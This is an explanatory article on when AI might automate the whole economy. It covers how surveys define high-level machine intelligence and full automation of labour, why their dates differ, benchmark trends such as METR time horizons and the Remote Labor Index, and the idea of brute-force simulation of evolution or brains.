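# Will AI automate the whole economy within decades? The forecasts, the limits of brute-force simulation, and how far to trust them

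## What do "full automation" and "brute-force simulation" mean?

Full automation means that machines do all the work in an economy. Some AI researchers and forecasters expect this within a few decades, and expect machines to take over most economic and political decisions too. Others think it will take a century or more. They disagree partly about technology and economics, but a fair amount of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things. The same forecast can seem absurd or almost unremarkable depending on which meaning the reader has in mind.

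Brute-force simulation means computing a natural or social process step by step and in detail, without a shortcut that predicts the outcome. Examples would be rerunning evolution inside a computer or copying a human brain neuron by neuron. Simulation is one conceivable route to machines that can do everything people can. Evolution produced human intelligence and brains embody it, so a good enough copy of either ought to work too. Forecasters have therefore used the computing power that simulation would need to estimate the latest likely date for full automation, reasoning that once computers can run the crudest method, at least one method will probably be available.

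### Four claims about one shop

"AI will automate the economy" can stand for at least four claims, each going further than the one before:

1. AI can do most tasks.
2. AI can do every task.
3. Machines could do every occupation at lower cost than people.
4. The economy in fact runs without human work.

The owner of a small grocery with one employee spends much of the week on emails to suppliers, bookkeeping, price lists and replies to complaints, and AI can plausibly do most of that now. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter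 of 2025. But the study included only tasks that a language model could at least attempt, so its results don't cover the grocery's physical work, such as carrying in crates of milk or mopping the floor.

So AI might do most of the tasks in the shop but not all, and the remaining tasks can matter more than their share suggests. Holden Karnofsky acknowledges this about scientific research in *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes. An AI that did 99% of the work, including proposing and running the experiments, but couldn't get regulatory clearance for them, might speed up science far less than one that did everything.

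Now suppose a robot can unload the van, mop the floor and refuse to sell beer to minors, so that AI can do every task in the shop. But if the robot costs $60 an hour to run and the hired hand costs $20, machines can't do the job at lower cost, and the owner keeps the hired hand.

If the price falls to $5 and similar machines can undercut nurses, roofers and everyone else, machines could do every occupation more cheaply than people. The grocery may still look the same. Perhaps nobody has built the robots in large numbers yet. The owner's licence to sell alcohol may require a named person to be responsible, and some customers come mainly for the conversation. The economy runs without human work only when obstacles like these are gone, in the grocery and everywhere else.

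In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander calls a version of this lag the "diffusion gap". He defines it as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and he gives a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten years. Both ends of the gap fall well short of full automation, since knowledge work excludes physical jobs such as unloading vans. Forecasts of this kind are hard to use unless readers can tell whether they refer to work AI could do or work it actually does.

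### What the surveys asked

Many of the dates in this debate come from a series of surveys that began in 2016. In one of them, the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the Berkeley research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the exact wording of the questions.

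High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when all occupations are "fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines "to carry out the task better and more cheaply than human workers". For both, AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any respect in which being human is itself an advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member.

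High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when AI can do every task more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when machines could do every occupation more cheaply. Neither milestone means that the economy will run without human labour. Grocers could still be working at the till when either is reached, because both definitions concern what machines could do, not whether businesses have adopted them.

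Respondents in the latest round, from December 2024, gave even odds of HLMI by 2042 but of FAOL only by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The gap is odd because the two are nearly the same by definition. As Grace and colleagues point out, an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be at least close to doing every occupation. The questions do differ in some smaller ways. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group, unlike the HLMI group, first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go.

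A less discussed ambiguity in FAOL is whether "for any occupation" means any single occupation or all occupations at once. Machines might be cheaper than people in any single occupation at today's prices but not in all of them at once, because replacing everyone would take vastly more chips, metal and electricity, whose prices would rise while wages fell.

Other authors use HLMI for something weaker. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it stood for *human-level* machine intelligence, which required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, excluding any that law or culture reserves for humans. That is a version of "AI can do most tasks", and it has no condition on cost. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mixes the two definitions. It cites the AI Impacts results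 of Grace and colleagues, who asked about every task, but describes HLMI as the ability to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Under that description, HLMI could arrive while machines were still unable to do the work of grocers, nurses and plumbers.

### Advising, deciding and holding authority

Work includes decisions, and "AI makes the decisions" is about as ambiguous as "AI does the work". In the grocery example, a program may only advise. It predicts a hot Saturday and suggests forty extra bags of ice, and the owner decides whether to order them. Or the program may make the decision and send the order itself, without anyone reviewing it. In both cases the owner still holds the authority, provided that she can cancel the order, change the rule or switch the program off, and that she bears the loss if the ice melts.

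Someone can keep authority over decisions without actually making them. An owner who has approved the last thousand orders without reading them has as much authority over them as before, but she no longer makes any real decisions about them. Similarly, in government, an official might use AI to draft advice for a minister, or a benefits office might let a program grant and refuse claims, while the legislature can still repeal the rules the program applies. Authority itself would be handed over only if the machine's choice stood even when the people concerned wanted to overrule it.

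The juror in the survey's example is one such case, because even if a machine weighed evidence better than twelve citizens do, its conclusion would not be a verdict unless the law changed. AI Impacts told respondents to leave these cases out, so its question covered whether machines could do the work of deciding, not who would be entitled to decide. HLMI could therefore arrive while humans still ran every court and parliament.

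### What a simulation would copy

Scientists usually look for shortcuts. For one planet going round one star, a formula gives the position at any future date, and nobody has to compute the years in between. With several planets pulling on one another there is in general no such formula, so astronomers compute all the forces, move everything forward a little, and repeat. That is brute force in the relevant sense. (Cold Takes also applies "brute-force" to the training of neural networks by huge amounts of trial and error. Training of that sort is crude and expensive, but it doesn't retrace a natural process, so it isn't simulation.)

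To rerun evolution, a programmer would start with simple simulated creatures, or just their nervous systems, make varied copies, test them, keep the better ones and repeat until one was as intelligent as a person. Programs that work this way on far smaller problems are called genetic algorithms. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) argue that the human example shows evolutionary search is one way to get intelligence, but doesn't rule out other ways, including easier ones.

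Brute-force simulation of a brain would copy the finished brain without repeating the process that made it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave much as the original does. It calls a model an "emulation" if it has all the relevant properties of the original, including its internal workings, and a "simulation" if it has only some of them. Because brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, an emulation doesn't have to match the original thought for thought, as long as it stays within the range of what the original might have done. The approach is attractive because, on the paper's hypothesis, the builders don't have to understand intelligence. They need a complete enough record of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment.

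Simulating an economy or a society would mean computing what each household, firm and public office does next, given what the others have just done. An evolved mind or an emulated brain could in principle be a worker and run the grocery, whereas a simulated society would help people make decisions. An official could change a tax in the simulation, run it forward ten years, and look at prices and jobs before trying the tax on real people.

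A simulation that is possible in principle may still not be feasible. Sandberg and Bostrom base the case for emulation on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a general-purpose computer can compute whatever a physical system computes, but they add that this wouldn't make the computation practical. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software* (2018) calls a simulation "hard", in a strict sense taken from physics, if the computing it needs grows so fast with the size of the system that no computer could finish in reasonable time. If each extra part doubles the work, ten parts multiply it by about a thousand and a hundred parts by about 10^30, and a computer ten times as fast can handle only three more parts. Other simulations grow more slowly. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing needed to rerun evolution from the number of neurons and the computing needed to simulate each one, so twice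 the neurons means twice the work. The total can be enormous, but faster computers reduce the time it takes in proportion to their speed.

### Units of computing

Two units for measuring computation look almost identical. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and a number of FLOP is a total amount of work. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a speed. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour, so comparing a total with a speed requires knowing how long the machine runs.

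For example, Shulman and Bostrom give a speed of 10^16 FLOP/s for Japan's K computer, the most powerful in the world when they wrote. A job of 10^24 FLOP would take that machine 10^24 ÷ 10^16 = 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years. (They write the speed as FLOPS, as many people do, and it is easy to misread the S as a plural.)

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a job of 10^24 FLOP is two orders of magnitude bigger than one of 10^22. People in this field count in orders of magnitude because their estimates are often no more precise than that, and because computers have tended to improve exponentially. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers, as of 2012, were improving by an order of magnitude roughly every 6.7 years. If that pace held, misjudging the size of a job by a factor of 100 would move the date it came within reach by about 13 years, and misjudging it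 by ten orders of magnitude would move the date by about 67 years.

### Medians and conditions

A forecaster's median date is the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It is not a prediction that the event will happen on that date. Someone with a median of 2050 could also give a 10% chance that it happens before 2032 and a 10% chance that it happens after 2150.

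A group's median is normally the middle member's answer, but AI Impacts calculates its headline dates slightly differently. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's pairs, average the curves, and use the year in which the average curve reaches 50% as the headline date.

The HLMI dates are also conditional, because respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance by some year on that assumption. She also sees a 20% chance of a war or collapse that wrecks research, in which case she would give HLMI only a 10% chance. Her overall probability for that year is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, so her overall even-odds date is later than the one she reports. It isn't clear whether a deliberate slowdown by governments would count as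 a disruption. The FAOL question didn't include this assumption, so those dates may already include some allowance for wars and collapses, but we can't tell from the answers how much.

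## When do forecasters expect full automation?

Forecasters' dates run from 2027 to well past 2100. Much of that spread comes from the wording of the questions, because people give late dates when asked about every occupation and early ones when asked about office work or AI research. Staff at AI companies and full-time AI forecasters also tend to expect faster change than the wider group of researchers who publish at AI conferences. Almost all of the forecasts concern what AI could do, and few give dates for an economy that actually runs without human work.

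### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the largest round, in October 2023, Grace and colleagues got answers from 2,778 researchers, compared with 738 in 2022 and, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 in 2016. To keep the survey short, they gave many questions to only some respondents. The 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question (about every task) collectively gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 who answered the FAOL question (about every occupation) collectively gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

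In 2022, forecasters gave even odds of HLMI by 2060 and FAOL by 2164, so those dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier in little more than a year. Grace and colleagues also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but that doesn't explain the change, since researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two. ChatGPT's release between the two rounds seems a more likely cause.

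The FAOL date went from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 survey, then to 2116 in the next one. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers moved their forecast for the automation of every occupation 28 years later, but moved their forecast for the automation of every task one year earlier. It is hard to think of any news about AI that would justify both changes.

For the latest round, in December 2024, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio gives the resulting dates as 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2098 for full automation of labour (FAOL), both earlier than in the 2023 survey. Researchers put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. But AI Impacts only published the results in September 2026, and the respondents had answered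 before any of the 2025 and 2026 models were released.

With a 10% response rate, the researchers who replied may not be representative of those invited. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have underrated the survey's methods because of various misunderstandings. She and her colleagues checked the 2023 round for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but it can't fully rule out that people with strong views about AI were more likely to answer. Companies building the most advanced AI also now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. If those researchers expect faster progress than others in the field, the survey's dates are later than a survey of the whole field would give.

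The combined dates also hide a lot of disagreement. In 2023, individual researchers' forecasts for HLMI ranged very widely. The confidence interval was narrower than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues point out that this is only because a larger sample gives a more precise average. Respondents didn't agree with each other any more than before. Some of the disagreement is related to where researchers studied, as those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

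### Why every occupation comes decades after every task

In 2023, the dates by which researchers gave these two nearly identical milestones a 50% chance of being reached were 69 years apart. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found this incoherent. He asked whether researchers really expect society to effectively leave AI that does everything better than people unused for several generations, even though AI would be doing the AI research too.

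Probably no individual respondent believes that. AI Impacts gave the two questions to different people, so the inconsistency is between groups. But it assigned people to the questions at random, so the two groups would have given roughly the same date if asked the same question. The gap must therefore come mostly from the questions.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know which feature of the questions is responsible. The HLMI group's assumption of undisrupted science probably explains only a little, since the FAOL group would have to be very pessimistic about the coming century to put its date 69 years later. The FAOL group's warm-up questions about particular jobs seem a more promising explanation. Someone who has just thought about surgeons, and then tried to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, has a hard-to-automate job in mind when answering the main question.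 The HLMI question's phrase "every task" brings no particular job to mind, and an AI researcher might well picture the sort of task the field uses to test models.

The median answers to the 2016 FAOL question are such round numbers that they look more like ways of saying "a long time" than the results of a calculation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists them as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. The forecast also depends heavily on how the answers are combined. The median answer puts a 50% chance at 2116, but AI Impacts' combined forecast for that round, which averages everyone's probability curves, reaches 50% only in 2136.

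Grace and colleagues also estimated these beliefs indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then extended that pace into the future. If someone has worked on computer vision for ten years and thinks it has come a third of the way, the rest would take another twenty years. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the HLMI group's 24 years and very far from the FAOL group's 93.

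So the HLMI date fits better with what researchers believe about their own areas, which is some reason to give it more weight. But the projection covers one area at a time. Human-level computer vision wouldn't let a machine run a grocery store, and the last area to reach human level could take far longer than the typical one. On the other hand, the projection assumes a constant pace, while 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said the first half.

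If HLMI and FAOL are really the same event, it makes sense to pool the answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this for the 2023 survey and finds a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. It recommends quoting such a range rather than a single median year. This is probably the fairest short summary of respondents' views, since it doesn't depend on choosing between the questions. It isn't much help to readers who think tasks and occupations really do differ, because for them it mixes forecasts of two events.

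### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also asked every question about dates in two ways. It asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone being reached to rise to 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance that the milestone would be reached within three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

The two versions of the question produce different forecasts, though they should draw out the same beliefs. In 2023, people who supplied years put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Supplying probabilities also led to later dates in 2016 and 2022.

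It isn't clear why this happens, but vague beliefs could explain it. A researcher might have only a rough sense that HLMI is a few decades off. If AI Impacts asks her when the chance will reach 50%, she might say twenty years. If it instead asks her for the chance within twenty years, 50% might seem rash for such a dramatic event, so she says 30%, and then 60% for fifty years. A straight line between those two answers crosses 50% at forty years, twice her answer to the first question, even though her beliefs are the same.

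The 2047 date combines both versions. Neither is obviously the right one, so 2047 is probably better read as a range of about 2040 to 2057, depending on how the question is asked, even before considering the FAOL question. The two versions give dates 17 years apart, which is more than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023. That movement seems real, because Grace and colleagues found a significant change among people who received the same version in both years, and because even the later of the 2023 dates, 2057, is earlier than the combined date from 2022. But when two surveys use different versions of the question, that alone could explain a difference of ten or fifteen years between them.

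### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A newer source of dates is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute uses it to regularly survey AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

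The panel's question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

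This definition is stricter than HLMI in one way, because the system has to beat very good professionals. It is looser in two others, because it leaves out physical work and allows AI that costs more than people. In the grocery, AGI would do the bookkeeping better than almost any bookkeeper, but it could cost $100 for work that a person would do for $20, and somebody would still have to carry in the milk.

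The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. If this happens, the median expert put it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People will often quote the 2050 figure without its condition, and that makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. An 80% chance that it happens at all, multiplied by a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, comes to only 40% by 2050. The same calculation gives 60% by 2065, so the unconditional even-odds date falls somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because multiplying two medians from a group doesn't give exactly the group's median for the product.)

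The more basic objection is that the Forecasting Research Institute asked what panelists will say rather than what will be true. It first came up over a different LEAP question, about which of several scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. The institute asked its experts what share of panelists would choose the "rapid" progress scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Its report presented this figure as though it were a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, according to updates on its *Introducing LEAP*. A commenter called titotal seems to have played an important part in that criticism.

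Two experts could both answer 23% and mean different things. One might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every panelist picks the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that none do. The other might be certain that the evidence will be murky and that 23% of panelists will pick it. Only the first expert thinks there is any chance of unmistakably rapid progress.

The AGI question avoids this confusion because its answer is a probability, but it is the probability that most of the panel will agree a system has met the conditions on cost and quality. An expert who is sure that a system will meet both conditions in 2040, but expects her colleagues to argue about it until 2048, should answer 2048. The date could also be too early, if most of the panel accepts an impressive system before it has met the conditions.

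People who look at the same systems can disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it could never exist. The poll defined AGI more loosely, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. A small online poll is weak evidence of what researchers in general believe, but it suggests that a panel could stay split on the question for years.

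But a vote at least provides a way to settle the question, and disagreement among panelists would more plausibly move the date by some years than by several decades. Leaving out physical work probably changes the date more than asking about agreement does.

The panel also made forecasts that can be checked sooner. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, as measured by the research group METR. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The median expert also expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks at that success rate by the end of 2026. By 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This fits Todd's (2026) finding, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, that most groups of forecasters have recently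 expected slower progress than occurred.

### Company staff and full-time forecasters

Some of the earliest dates come from people who work with the most advanced systems every day. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, asked Anthropic's staff and the American public how much of their present jobs AI could handle by 2030. Over half of the staff said 80% or more, compared with 5% of US workers. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the surveys covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults, both in August 2026. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, and US workers expected 28%.

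Part of this gap arises because each person was judging their own job, and work at an AI company presumably involves much more desk work and less physical labor than the average American job. A roofer and a programmer could agree completely about the future of AI and still give very different answers. But the groups also disagreed about a question that was the same for everyone, with 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expecting AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff may know things that the public doesn't, or they may have talked themselves into believing in their own product, and the survey can't show which.

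The staff don't seem to think their forecast means losing their jobs soon, since 95% expected Anthropic's headcount to grow within a year. This is probably because an employer can still need people when AI can do most of their work, at least at first, though it could also mean that the staff don't quite believe their own answers. But in both groups, the people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

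The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, gives even earlier dates. Its November 2026 forecasts put the chance of AI that can automate most office tasks before 2028 at up to 65%, according to Jauns.lv's *2027. gads varētu kļūt par pagrieziena punktu darba tirgū*, a Latvian news report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director and lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as writing that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Forecasters use "intelligence explosion" to mean a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

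These are forecasts about office work and AI research. Even if both come true on time, machines could not do every occupation until robots could also unload vans and mop floors. Kokotajlo also belongs to a small community worried about AI catastrophes, and his forecasts are early even by its standards. According to Mother Jones, most of its members think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

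### Forecasts of actual use

Fewer forecasts cover what AI will do in the economy, and those for the near future are modest. Portfolio reports that LEAP's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expects 10%. Assisting with an hour of work is also far from replacing it. Scott Alexander's forecast for the "diffusion gap" has no starting date, so it doesn't give a year.

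The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will rank with electricity, 24% that it will rank with agriculture, and 11% that it will rank with the rise of humans. An economy without human work would surely belong in one of the last two categories, which have a combined chance of 35%. Those categories would also include many other outcomes, so the experts' chance of full automation in actual use by 2040 is presumably well below 35%.

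The table orders the forecasts by how much work they cover, from parts of office work to every occupation. Forecasts about actual use come last.

| What the forecast is about | Who gave it, and when | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks | LEAP experts and superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Even odds by 2030 (experts) or 2028 (superforecasters) | Forecasting Research Institute |
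| A feedback loop in AI research | Daniel Kokotajlo, November 2026 | 2027 | Mother Jones |
| AI can do at least 80% of the respondent's own job | Anthropic staff and US workers, August 2026 | Over half of staff and 5% of workers expect it by 2030 | Sacher and colleagues |
| AI can automate most office tasks | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Up to 65% before 2028 | Jauns.lv |
| AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | 22.3% say it already does; 24.3% expect it within two years | Playtech |
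| Most panelists agree that AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | LEAP experts and superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Machines could do every task more cheaply than people (HLMI) | 1,714 AI researchers, October 2023 | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| The same | AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by 2042 | Portfolio |
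| Machines could do every task or occupation (pooled answers) | AI researchers, October 2023 | 20% by 2048, 80% by 2103 | AI Impacts |
| Machines could do every occupation more cheaply than people (FAOL) | 774 AI researchers, October 2023 | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
| The same | AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by 2098 | Portfolio |
| Share of US working hours that generative AI assists | LEAP experts and the public | 18% (experts) or 10% (public) by 2030 | Portfolio |
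| AI has affected society at least as much as agriculture did | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 35% by 2040 | Forecasting Research Institute |

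## Why might automation be complete within decades?

People who expect full automation within a few decades mostly reason from trends. AI systems have been improving quickly on tests of useful work, and if this continues, they will soon be able to do most work that people do on computers. Successful systems bring in money, which pays for more chips and research. AI also does a growing share of AI research, which could speed up progress further. And AI that is good at engineering could design robots and write the software that controls them, which would extend automation from computer work such as bookkeeping to physical work such as roofing, nursing and unloading vans.

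Not all of this has to be right for automation to arrive within decades. Steady progress over thirty years might be enough, even if AI never speeds up AI research very much. Automation by around 2030 would require nearly all of it to be right. Much of the evidence is about computer work, and almost none is about robots.

### METR's time horizons

METR tracks a widely cited trend, the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the best models' horizon has doubled every four to seven months.

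Going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes about seven doublings, or a little over two years at the faster pace and about four years at the slower one.

But METR can no longer measure the best models well. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the Mythos preview had already reached that level by May. METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, so it needs many tasks that the model fails. Once a model completes most of the longest ones, the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. Harder tasks would fix this, but someone has to write them and pay experts to spend days or weeks on each.

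A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that nobody checks, and the Mythos preview's horizon at 80% is 3.1 hours, much shorter than its horizon at 50%. The tasks are mostly about software, so the trend may not apply to other work.

### Text tasks and freelance projects

Mertens and colleagues studied text-based tasks from far more occupations. They had 41 language models attempt the tasks and asked people with experience in the relevant job to rate each answer from 1 to 9. A score of at least 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. Across all the models, 60% of answers met that standard, but only 27% were better than an average worker's.

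Models' success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take a person ten times as long, a much gentler decline than METR found for software. This makes time horizons misleading here. Success rates rose by 8 to 10 points a year, which is fast but much less dramatic than the growth in time horizons. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the task length at which models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend, but doubling the task length lowers the success rate by only about two points.

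If that continues, models will produce acceptable answers to 88–97% of these tasks by 2030, and better-than-average answers to 78–91%. Mertens and colleagues regard this as an upper bound, because computing power and algorithms may not keep improving at the recent pace. They used GPT-4 to select tasks that a language model could shorten by at least 10%, so the projection leaves out the tasks that looked least promising for AI.

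The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, because the AI has to deliver a finished project. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it for the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it consists of 240 projects that freelancers had been paid for on the platform Upwork, such as 3D models, architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The typical project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raise the average price to $633. For each project, three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. They agree 94.4% of the time.

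In October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of freelance projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%.) Fable 5 still has the highest score on Scale AI's leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

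In late 2025, AI could produce acceptable answers to 70% of text tasks but failed 97.5% of freelance projects. One reason is that a freelance project usually involves several files and professional software, and one bad part can spoil it. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. The index also requires work as good as a professional's, while Mertens and colleagues counted minimally sufficient work as a success.

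The bathroom example also shows the risk of measuring progress with an AI judge instead of human evaluators. The judge that the Center for AI Safety tried passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. Its results had matched theirs for earlier models, so its scores would have made progress look much faster than it was.

### Extrapolating the Remote Labor Index

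How soon could AI do 90% of these projects? A percentage can't rise in a straight line forever, so forecasters often extrapolate the logarithm of the odds (the ratio of successes to failures). A straight line on this scale becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages, which rises slowly near 0%, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%.

The log-odds of the two readings, and of the 90% target, are:

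- October 2025: ln(0.025 ÷ 0.975) = −3.66
- July 2026: ln(0.158 ÷ 0.842) = −1.67
- Target: ln(0.90 ÷ 0.10) = 2.20

The log-odds rose by 1.99 in nine months, or about 0.22 a month. At that pace, the remaining 3.87 would take 17.5 months, until the end of 2027. Using 16.1% instead of 15.8% makes almost no difference.

This date is very uncertain because it comes from a line through two points, which always fits perfectly and so can't show whether the trend is straight. The scores are also based on few successes. The first agent's 2.5% means six projects out of 240, and if it had happened to complete nine, the date would be about five months later. The choice of model matters even more. Without Fable 5, the best score in July 2026 would have been Opus 4.8's 8.3%, and the line would not reach 90% until spring 2029.

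The testers also changed the agent software between the two readings. In the latest round they let the AI operate ordinary desktop programs, gave it up to 24 hours per project, and added a second AI that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. They raised the budget from $30 per project at launch to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. No score on Scale AI's leaderboard from before this round is above 4.2%, so most of the rise came at the same time as the new set-up. Presumably both better models and better tools contributed. Better tools are real progress, because customers would use them too, but the gain from first adding a critic can't be repeated.

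Even if the line is accurate for the first half of the projects, the rest may be harder in ways it doesn't reflect. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index didn't fall as projects got longer, so METR's method doesn't work there. Models still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. If the last 20% of projects all need a skill that models lack, the curve will flatten at 80% until somebody finds a way to teach them that skill.

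Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour, anything that involves talking to the client, and projects whose results take a long time to judge, so a score of 90% on the index would not mean that AI could do 90% of remote work, let alone 90% of the work in the whole economy. In the grocery, the AI might design the new logo, but the index doesn't test whether it could negotiate with a supplier.

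So the trend supports a weaker claim, that AI has gone from almost useless at whole projects to occasionally good enough in less than a year. Progress this fast makes it hard to be confident that computer work will take many decades to automate.

### Does success pay for more investment?

Whether AI pays for its own improvement depends heavily on its reliability. If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on every project in the index and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each acceptable project would cost about $950, more than the $633 that the average freelancer charged. A person would also have to check all the failures. At a 50% success rate, each acceptable project would cost $300, and AI would be clearly cheaper. Modest improvements in reliability could therefore make a lot of automation profitable fairly suddenly.

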